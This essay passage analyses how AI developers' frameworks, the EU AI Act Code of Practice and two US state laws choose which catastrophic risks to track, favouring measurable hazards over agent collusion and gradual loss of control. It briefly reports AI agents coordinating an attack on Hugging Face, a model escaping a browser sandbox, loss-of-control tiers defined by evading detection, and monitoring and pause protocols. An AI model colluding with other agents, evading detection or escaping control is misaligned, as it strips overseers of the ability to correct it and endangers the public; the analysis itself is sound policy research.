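OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework in September 2026. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and had promised to revise the framework. It wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. It did not mention changing the inclusion criteria.

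OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on its legal duties, shows what can happen to a listed hazard that lacks a good test. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code names. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model. But without a tier, no test result for manipulation can stop a release.

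Meta has replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the list. The thresholds now depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, rather than whether it would "uniquely enable" one. Such a contribution now also prompts a new threat-modelling exercise, which should help Meta notice models that make only part of a catastrophe easier.

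Meta has made the demand for measurement more explicit. It now identifies some outcomes that it considers potentially catastrophic, but it won't designate them as catastrophic outcomes under the framework until further research allows them to be "rigorously measured". This is unusually direct evidence for the critics' argument. However, Meta isn't ignoring these outcomes, since it says they warrant investigation now.

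### Immature research as a reason to exclude a risk

Cohere leaves out self-replicating AI because it considers the research immature. This is a reasonable objection to setting a threshold, since a threshold based on poor studies could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the risk out altogether.

Poor research makes a risk estimate less certain, but doesn't by itself make the risk smaller. Suppose the estimates from good studies of one disaster are 0.5%, 1% and 2%, each equally likely to be right. The average is about 1.2%. For another disaster, the estimates from crude studies are 0.1%, 1% and 10%, also equally likely, and the average is 3.7%. Both have the same middle estimate, but the poorly studied disaster is about three times as likely on average. This result depends on the ranges, which are invented, and it would reverse if most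 poorly studied risks turned out to be imaginary. Cohere would have to argue that most of them are, and can't show that from the state of the research alone.

OpenAI reached a similar judgment about self-replication but responded differently. It considered the threat models too immature for a tracked category, so it made self-replication a research category and promised to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It will also require protection against some research-category behaviour, such as undermining safeguards, once a model reaches a high level in a tracked category. A developer can therefore keep a hazard on its list of risks while admitting that it has no good test for it.

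### How measured risks become easier to measure

Excluding a risk because no test for it exists can make it less likely that anyone will build one. When a developer tracks a hazard, its staff need evaluations for each major model. Those evaluations give outside researchers something to improve and funders and journalists scores to compare. The next version of the test is better, so the hazard meets the measurability criterion more easily. Researchers who want to study an untracked hazard have to invent the test, find the money and persuade somebody to use the result.

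Suppose funders pay for 100 new tests a year and divide them among hazards in proportion to the tests that already exist. One hazard starts with 90 tests, another with ten and a third with none. After five years, the totals are 540, 60 and zero. The ratio between the first two stays the same, but the third can never get a test under this rule. Real funders are less mechanical, and OpenAI's research categories are a deliberate attempt to fund tests that don't yet exist, although most of the hazards in those categories are closely related to the tracked ones.

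A dashboard published in September 2026 shows how a list of risks can shape the evidence that people gather. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard, which is meant to show journalists, policy analysts and the public what lies behind claims about AI safety. The researchers sorted 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the Code names, and tested 18 models. Each model and company gets a grade from F− to A+ for each risk, and users can click through to the benchmarks behind it.

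The researchers linked benchmarks to risks using the AI risk repository, which lists many more harms than the four named risks. They then kept the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence for each of those four. This was a sensible way to build a dashboard about the Code. Visitors can compare nine companies on CBRN, but the dashboard has no row for what the companies' agents do together. It describes loss of control as people's inability to direct, correct or shut down a model, which leaves out the risk that society slowly comes to depend on many models.

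Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be weakly represented or absent, and they published their code so that others can add benchmarks. But users may not notice the gaps. Of 21 surveyed people who had explored the dashboard, 20 rated their understanding of what the scores meant highly, but only ten did so for what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, but the result suggests that people find it easier to understand a score than to recognize what has not been scored.

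The dashboard illustrates only the start of the loop, in which a named risk attracts organised evidence. It doesn't show that the scores then bring in researchers or money. A public incident can also break the loop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months after the attack on Hugging Face, says the company has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests whether the barriers hold, but would not show how agents behave when they are allowed to talk to each other. It is still a test of a multi-agent hazard at a company whose framework has no category for one.

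### Evidence that favours the measurable and the familiar

Governments face the same problem when they wait for evidence before regulating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a policy based only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, because researchers don't choose what to study at random.

Some effects are much easier to measure than others. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and easy to check the result. Models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. A developer that counted only hostile statements would conclude that it had solved the problem.

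Another reason is that it is easier to find evidence for harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every launch would still survive nine in a row 39% of the time. The warnings were evidence too, but successful flights were easier to count.

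When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Applied strictly, this demand for precedent would exclude even familiar hazards such as CBRN uplift. OpenAI accepts that new risks may need significant safeguards even when the harm has never happened. In effect, it has relaxed the demand for precedent and kept the demand for measurement. Biological weapons can meet that standard because tests exist for them, even though there is no record of AI-enabled attacks. The change does little for gradual loss of control, which still lacks tests as well as precedent.

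Casper and colleagues give examples but don't estimate how far the evidence is skewed or how many risks it hides. They also want more regulation, but they don't conclude that evidence is unnecessary. They want governments to begin with rules that make it easier to identify and study AI risks.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The demand for measurement is harder to defend because tests for familiar hazards don't always clearly measure those hazards. Casper and colleagues report that Ren and colleagues examined benchmarks meant to assess whether AI systems are harmless and found that many mainly reflected a model's general capabilities. This can happen when a safety question also tests reading comprehension. If models have to find the dangerous step in a long set of instructions, one that is better at reading will score higher, whatever it would do with the instructions. A developer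 could then report progress on safety each time it built a more capable model.

Emmerson and colleagues' results suggest that not every benchmark has this fault, because capability alone can't explain how the models ranked on safety. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, averaged 72 out of 100, while the newer Llama 4 Maverick averaged 61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 60.

Their work shows a different weakness, however. Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the researchers reworded each request in several ways and also placed it in a realistic scenario with background documents. Counting only the worst response to each request lowered the models' scores by 15 to 37 points. Some fall was inevitable, because the worst of several results can't be higher than their average. But the small Llama model's score fell the most, to 36, so for many requests at least one version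 got through despite the model's good average.

Rewording a question can also change what it tests. A human rater who did not know the purpose of each change compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. This was true of 96% of the items on loss of control but only 67% of those on manipulation, where half of the simple paraphrases failed. Each risk had only 24 items, but the results suggest that some of the four named risks are harder to test than others. Manipulation is also the one for which OpenAI has no tiers.

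Developers know that their tests are indirect. OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as measuring proxies for a dangerous capability. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it adds that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. For example, a model that fails a virology exam probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that passes might still be no use in a laboratory.

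### The case for a measurable trigger

Developers still have a serious reason to insist on tests. If a company promised to pause once its models began to erode human influence, managers with a release planned for next month would say this hadn't happened yet, while critics might say it had happened years ago. Nobody could show that either side was wrong, so the promise wouldn't restrain anyone, and a manager could also use it to stop a rival team's project.

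Meta defended its original criteria in similar terms, saying it wanted a framework that staff could implement and that led to evidence-based decisions. It did not want to spread its efforts across many theoretical risks that its technology might never pose. Tracking every risk has a real drawback, since it diverts people to speculative hazards when they could be examining a model's knowledge of pathogens.

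OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a defined threshold can lead to strict precautions. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on it. The monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The Hugging Face incident contributed to the wider slowdown, but OpenAI attributes the additional monitoring of Astra to the cyber finding. The warnings about coordinating agents, for which there was no such threshold, had led only to ordinary security fixes.

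But developers don't hold familiar hazards to the standard this defence implies. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, Meta admitted that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive numbers for uplift. It left the judgment to experts and the final decision to senior staff. OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that accepts expert judgment for biological weapons needs to explain why it doesn't do the same for agent collusion.

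Experts who judge biological uplift start from test results that other experts can dispute, while those who judge collusion between AI systems have far less to start from. This partly justifies treating the two hazards differently, but the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as researchers run more multi-agent experiments. A developer that accepts one hazard on expert judgment but excludes the other until there are rigorous measurements of it is holding the familiar hazard to a lower standard.

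Using numbers doesn't remove discretion either. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard choose how much a model's general capability should count against it, and no benchmark can determine the right weight. The combined score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score and *c* is capability, both on a scale of 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight the user chooses. Suppose two models both score 80 for safety, but one has a capability of 20 and the other 60. Their combined scores are both 80 when the weight is zero, but at a weight of 0.5 the more capable model drops to about 57 while the less capable one stays at 80.

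### Whether rules without numbers can bind

Critics of the measurability criterion reply that a developer can bind itself with a rule stated in words, and some of OpenAI's recent practice supports them. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule contains no measure of how dangerous the model is. It works because specific people must decide by a deadline, and the activity is paused if they remain unsure.

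A developer could write a similar rule for agents that contact each other without permission. Logs would show the contact, so the developer wouldn't first have to estimate how much damage a thousand agents could do. Such a rule might have forced OpenAI to look harder at the agents' message board before July 2026.

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a broad standard can stop a valuable product. But outsiders can't tell from this which standard the model failed to meet, or whether the next model will face the same one.

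Wording can also leave a company too much discretion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places a model in the middle tier for loss of control if the model can reliably evade detection and its impact is "broadly equivalent" to an expert human's on complex, sustained tasks. OpenAI says these tiers, except those for self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially. A developer that can redefine a tier as its models approach it has made only a weak commitment.

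Gradual loss of control is the hardest case for rules stated in words as well as for tests, because it may involve no event that could trigger a warning. A developer could instead promise to follow a procedure. For example, it might supply a ministry with an AI system for drafting regulations only if the ministry keeps enough trained staff to do the work by hand, and proves it by switching the system off for one week a year. An auditor could check whether the exercise took place without measuring human influence. But the auditor could not tell whether one week a year is enough, and a ministry that disliked the condition could buy from a competitor.

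## How legal duties and incentives favour listed risks

Companies that train the most advanced AI models also have legal reasons to look for some risks before others. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required them to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", broadly large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities. The Act is vague about how to do this, and the Code sets out one way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, and calls this a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and says it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign.

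What regulators look for in a signatory's risk assessment therefore depends heavily on how the Code divides up risks.

### An open search beside four named risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories must always treat four specified risks as systemic: CBRN uplift, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also run an open-ended search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

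In the open search, a signatory first lists candidate risks, drawing on research, incident reports, near misses and any relevant information it has received from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate, and finally decides which ones are systemic risks that stem from its model.

The specified risks skip all three steps, so nobody has to think of them or defend them at screening. In the invented example near the start, letting the ten familiar hazards skip the first two stages would leave 8.1 of them on the final list instead of 6.6, while the number of unfamiliar ones would stay at 1.3. This advantage counts as drift only if the drafters picked the listed risks for reasons other than their importance.

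Signatories must still carry out the open search. When they compile candidates, they must draw on a list of examples that includes risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. They must also describe their search in the report they send to the AI Office before releasing a model. A recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and calls for extrapolating current adoption rates when identifying risks. A company that took this seriously would have to consider what happens when most firms use its model, which is where gradual loss of control would begin.

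The European Commission defines the specified risk of loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". This does not cover a society's growing dependence on many models, so that risk would have to be identified through the open-ended search for other risks.

METR (2025) published an example framework that companies can use as a template. It is based mainly on the Code, with the four specified risks as the primary categories and any others as additional. METR says the document doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. But a company that uses it starts with those four risks already listed and must add any others itself.

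### What a candidate must show

A candidate risk from the open search must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. Appendix 1.2 of the Code takes these three essential characteristics from the AI Act.

The requirement about capabilities probably excludes the most risks. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of firms replaced their clerks with a two-year-old model because it had become cheap, the effect on wages and tax revenue could be very large, but it would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The pricing software at German petrol stations would fail the requirement for the same reason. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents could meet it, because such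 an attack depends on skills that only the strongest models have.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objected to this condition when it appeared in the third draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the rules already apply only to unusually powerful models, so making each risk pass a further test of capability screens twice. It adds that the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But the Code's chairs, the independent experts who led the drafting, call the link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition. The wording supports the chairs, because the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities even if a model's reach shows that an impact is significant. If that reading is right, the EU's legislators created the screen, and the Code's drafters could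 do little about it.

CDT makes a better argument when it cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Some harms to fundamental rights may therefore grow with capability and so meet the test.

Appendix 1.2 also lists six contributing characteristics, none of which is required. A risk counts as more systemic if it grows with capability, grows with reach, develops rapidly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or can be set off by a small number of actors or events. Gradual loss of control plausibly has all of these except rapid development and the small number of triggers. Listing rapid development makes the search favour sudden harms, but slow ones can still qualify. In this respect, the Code is more open than the criteria OpenAI and Meta set for themselves.

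The Code also names hazards that developers' frameworks leave out. An appendix lists "colluding" with other AI systems, along with miscoordination and conflict with them, as possible sources of systemic risk. The suggested safety measures include ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying each agent and monitoring incidents. But the Code lists collusion as a source of risk rather than as a risk itself, and most of its duties apply only to risks that the signatory has identified. A careful signatory could treat collusion as a source of cyber offence and test for it under that risk, which would cover something like the Hugging Face attack, but a less careful one could record that it had considered collusion and do nothing further.

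### Testing a risk that is already on the list

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This requirement is part of the commitment on risk analysis, which applies to each systemic risk that a signatory has already identified. The testing is meant to improve understanding of that risk, rather than to search for unlisted ones. For example, testers studying cyber offence would explore freely, but only within that area.

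They might still find something else by accident, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board. Information about the model counts as an input to the next round of identification, so such a discovery could lead to a new entry if someone reported it to the people who compile the list.

Outside experts are no more likely to catch risks the provider missed. CDT pointed out that, under the third draft, external assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified and did not have to look for others. The final Code likewise calls for external evaluation of each identified risk, but not for external review of which risks were selected.

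After analysing a risk, a signatory has to decide whether it is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined by the model's capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let companies define tiers by harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use. These criteria can now supplement capabilities but can't replace them. A tier for gradual loss of control would fit this requirement badly, because the same model could be harmless in a country where few firms use it and dangerous where the whole civil service does.

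As an exception, the final Code lets signatories use other appropriate criteria when tiers don't suit a risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. The lack of a good test is therefore not a valid reason to leave out an unlisted risk, although OpenAI and Meta treat it as one in their own frameworks.

Manipulation is a specified risk, so signatories must set measurable tiers for it. OpenAI's document on its legal duties has none, which seems inconsistent with Measure 4.1 and shows that putting a risk on the mandatory list does not guarantee that companies will measure it.

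Tiers also determine which risks companies must forecast. For every risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It may use forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. All four specified risks need tiers and therefore forecasts, but a company doesn't have to forecast a risk it handles under the exception.

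### How the drafts moved risks between lists

The mandatory list changed while the Code was being written. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and several wanted particular risks moved.

| Risk | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
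|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift and cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Optional | Example for the open search |
| Sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | For consideration | Optional | Example for the open search |

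In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen the mandatory risks. They considered the danger itself, such as how fast a harm develops and whether anyone can reverse it. They also considered how well people already knew the risk. It had to be sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks, model providers had to be able to assess it, and somebody had to have shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

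The Code's drafters used conditions about existing practice to decide which risks would be mandatory. This is the clearest evidence in the Code's history that familiarity affected the choice, because a new hazard can't meet these conditions, however severe it is. The conditions made sense for a mandatory list, since a legal duty to assess something that nobody knows how to assess would be hard to obey. But the drafters also encouraged companies to use the same considerations to find further risks, which would have extended the preference for familiar hazards to the open-ended search. The final Code's appendix on that search leaves out the conditions about existing practice.

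The third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Its drafters said other laws could deal better with the risks they had made optional. CDT replied that those laws mostly regulate finished AI systems or large online platforms, so a model provider might fall under none of them. In an April 2025 open letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, campaigners protested that fundamental rights and protection from sexual abuse material had become voluntary.

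Some in industry wanted a shorter mandatory list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to move harmful manipulation to the optional lists. It argued that manipulation is especially difficult to measure at the model level because it depends on how people deploy the model. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which commented on the same draft, repeated the company's objections to the choice of mandatory risks and welcomed regular updates that would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

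Neither side got all it wanted. Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, though it is hard to measure. Discrimination did not return to the list, but signatories must draw on it and the abuse material as examples in the open search.

The final Code covers some structural and gradual risks less explicitly than the second draft did, and others more. The second draft's risks for consideration included harm to "human agency" and dependence across whole systems on a small number of models. Neither phrase is in the final list of examples, although both describe gradual loss of control better than anything that remains. The final list adds concentration of power. Companies also consider collusion and miscoordination when identifying risks under the final Code, whereas the second draft required them to do so only when analysing risks they had already identified.

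The lists may change again. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and can issue guidance in the meantime. But an update binds only the signatories that sign it, and they can withdraw at any time. This probably makes it harder to add a mandatory risk that companies don't already test for.

### The work that comes with a fifth risk

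A company that identifies a fifth systemic risk cannot simply write it down. It takes on at least nine tasks:

1. It develops scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. It gathers information that doesn't depend on a particular model, for example from research, incident records and interviews.
3. It runs state-of-the-art evaluations. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
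4. It models the route from the AI model to the harm.
5. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
6. It monitors the risk after release and gives independent evaluators free access to the model.
7. It finds qualified outsiders to evaluate the risk before release.
8. It sets and justifies tiers or other criteria for what is acceptable, and plans safeguards for each tier.
9. It reports all this to the AI Office and keeps the report up to date, usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

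If a company adds a risk to the list and then finds it unacceptable, it is not allowed to go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk. Each addition could therefore delay a release.

The nine tasks involve less work than their number might suggest, because some overlap, companies can share methods, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A company that looks for outside evaluators and finds none may proceed if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Companies would most often fail to find evaluators for new kinds of risk.

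An unfamiliar risk can also create more work than a familiar one. A signatory can skip some of the work on a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It shows this by comparing the two models' scores on light benchmarks for general capabilities and for the capabilities behind that risk. Such benchmarks exist for CBRN uplift and cyber offence but not for a gradual loss of influence, so the signatory would struggle to claim the exemption for that risk. The exemption from six-monthly updates requires similar safety on every identified risk, so the signatory could lose this exemption for the whole model by identifying one risk without a benchmark.

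The AI Office would notice at once if a report had no chapter on cyber offence, which is a listed risk. The omission of a risk outside the four listed is hard to detect. To object to a missing chapter on economic dependence, for example, officials would first have to think of the risk and then argue that it meets all three essential characteristics.

The threat of a fine could still outweigh the cost of assessing another risk. The AI Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Suppose, for illustration, that assessing a fifth risk would cost this company €2 million. A one in 300 chance of the maximum fine would make the assessment worthwhile, but if the realistic penalty for one missing risk were €10 million, the chance would have to be one in five.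 The incentive to search widely therefore depends on how the AI Office treats omissions.

### Catastrophe in two American laws

California and New York define the harms that concern them more narrowly than the EU does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

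- the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to come about through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it. The definition did not explicitly require the harm to come from a single incident. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the table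 below compares two ways of drafting a definition and is not a guide to the law in force.

| Hypothetical harm | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist kills 200 people with a pathogen that a model helped design | Covered | Covered |
| Autonomous agents steal $150 from each of ten million bank accounts | Covered only if the thefts count as a single incident | Covered, since the losses add up to $1.5 billion |
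| Pricing programs learn to keep fuel prices high and cost drivers $1.5 billion over several years | Not covered | Probably not covered, since price-fixing is normally a crime only if there is an agreement |
| Citizens slowly lose influence as the state comes to depend on AI | Not covered | Not covered |

The bank thefts show that the words "single incident" matter, because harm spread over millions of events could meet New York's earlier definition more easily than California's. Lawyers could argue that one campaign by one group of agents is a single incident, but they could hardly argue this about price rises over several years. Even without those words, the law would still exclude most structural and gradual risks. Both definitions also require a weapon, a crime or, in California, a model that escapes control, and the fuel prices and the loss of influence involve none of these.

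Narrow definitions are useful in laws that impose duties and penalties, because a company needs to know when it has broken the law. Neither definition prevents a developer from looking for other risks, but the developer gets no legal credit for doing so.

### Why rewarded tasks crowd out others

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives a standard economic explanation of what happens when only part of a job is rewarded. It models an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores drills the tested skills and spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. If the unmeasured work matters enough and competes with the measured work for the employee's effort, the employer may do best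 to offer no bonus.

The same reasoning can apply to a safety team that divides its effort between listed risks (*L*) and unlisted ones (*U*). In a simplified version, the total cost of the team's effort is

*L*²/2 + *U*²/2 + *LU*/2.

The first two terms make each task harder the more the team does of it. The third makes work on one task raise the cost of the other, because both need the same people. The team gets a reward *r* for each unit of effort on listed risks, such as a satisfied regulator. For each unit on unlisted risks it gets a reward of 1, which might be no more than its own concern about them. It increases each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, so that

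*r* = *L* + *U*/2 and 1 = *U* + *L*/2.

| Reward for work on listed risks | Effort on listed risks | Effort on unlisted risks | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The team stops looking for unlisted risks even though nobody has told it to stop or reduced the reward for looking. It works more hours in total, so an observer who counted only hours would see an improvement.

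This result depends on the same staff working on both listed and unlisted risks. If separate people with their own budget worked on unlisted risks, the third term of the cost would be zero and *U* would stay at 1, whatever the reward for listed risks. The Code acknowledges the general problem by describing incentives and independence that encourage an unbiased risk assessment as signs of a healthy risk culture, but a signatory can show such a culture in other ways.

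No study has tested this model on AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from the Digital Services Act, another EU law, which requires very large online platforms to assess broad systemic risks. An early analysis of the first round of reports, cited by CDT, warned that platforms had concentrated on risks from users' posts and neglected risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms. This fits the model if user content is easier to document than service design. But platforms may also have preferred to blame their users, and the warning came from campaigners who wanted stricter assessments.

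### Commercial and institutional incentives

Five other incentives might have a similar effect, and the evidence for them is uneven.

There is evidence that competitors influence how much safety work companies do. Anthropic, for example, gives its competitors' behaviour as a reason for no longer making some promises unconditionally. Competition plausibly also narrows the search for new risks, but this is conjecture. A company that names a fifth risk takes on extra work that a competitor naming only four avoids. It may also get little public credit because, as CSET notes, companies have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. The German submission, which cites "finite risk management resources", shows that at least some in industry wanted fewer duties, but not whether their real motive was the cost or the stated problem of measurement.

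Lawyers may worry that a written list of risks will help someone sue the company later by showing that it foresaw the harm. The Code has a recital stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but none that gives the same assurance about identifying a risk. This explanation is also conjecture. A court could also fault a company for never looking for an obvious danger, so a cautious lawyer might recommend a longer list.

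Experts are easier to hire for listed risks because candidates can point to a relevant degree or a published test. The Code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate relevant to the risk, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field, and it accepts equivalent experience where a field is new. According to the German submission, few outside experts can assess systemic risks in models. The submission also argues that the suggested qualifications favour one kind of assessor, even though large companies may have research teams design a test and security engineers run it. This is some evidence that experts are scarce, but none of these sources measures how a team's background changes the risks it finds.

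Governments tend to ask about risks for which they already have agencies and experts, and security services have long been concerned with weapons and cyberattacks. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is direct evidence of a government narrowing what it asks about, although it may have chosen those risks because they are the most dangerous. In the EU, the problem seems to be partly a shortage of staff. The Code's chairs observed that AI Office staff faced constant urgent deadlines and that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job", so they proposed a foresight unit. Officials without time to look for new risks are unlikely to ask companies about them.

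Signatories must assess systemic risks "stemming from the model" and assign responsibility for managing them to specified levels of the company. These duties work well for risks from a single model, such as one that can help build a weapon. They work badly when a country comes to depend on AI through the products of five companies, because no single model causes that dependence. Whether companies have dropped risks for this reason is unknown. The reports that might settle the question go to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

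## Whether the focus on familiar hazards is justified

Habits of thought, the demand for measurement and legal duties can all push a search towards listed risks, but this doesn't mean the lists are wrong, because a company could choose the right hazards for poor reasons. Developers also have an argument for concentrating on weapons, cyber offence and uncontrolled models, and researchers at Google DeepMind have set out much of it.

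### The case for a short list

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harms serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
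- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper by Shah and colleagues deals only with misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because testing and other ordinary engineering practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because there are so many, they often need different approaches, and a developer can rarely create the norms or institutions that would help. They knew about these risks, since co-author Allan Dafoe had proposed the structural perspective with Zwetsloot six years earlier.

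At full strength, the case for a short list has four premises:

1. The listed hazards are the most severe and the closest. A small group of attackers or a single model could kill thousands of people, and models are already acquiring the necessary skills.
2. Developers can do most about these hazards, because they can train a model to refuse requests, restrict who uses it and stop thieves from copying it.
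3. Structural harms belong to governments, which can tax, regulate markets and negotiate with other states, and which voters can remove.
4. Attention is scarce, and a team that spreads it over dozens of vague risks protects no one.

Only the first premise supports warranted convergence as defined earlier, because it is the only one about how important the hazards are. The others give reasons for deliberate prioritisation, but a hazard is no less important when someone else is better placed to deal with it.

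Shah and colleagues accept that developers must prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence that models have the dangerous capabilities. But they give priority to risks where they can foresee how those capabilities may arise, and defer more speculative ones. This standard suits hazards that come with a new capability better than it suits gradual loss of control, which older models could also cause.

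### A forecast that came true

Cyber offence provides the best evidence for the first premise. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and cybersecurity has remained on the framework's list of hazards. A model now reaches the critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

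OpenAI did not loosen this definition to fit its results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* included almost identical wording before OpenAI's first release at the lower "High" level in February 2026, and OpenAI did not announce that Astra had met the critical threshold until 1 September.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

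Astra reached the top level for cyber offence less than three years after the framework first appeared, so the developers who listed that hazard seem to have judged its importance well. If they had listed it only because it was easy to test, we would expect many tests but have no particular reason to expect a model to reach the top level. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and announced the result. The result also shows a capability, not harm that anyone has suffered, and it is little help in judging whether weapons uplift belongs on the list.

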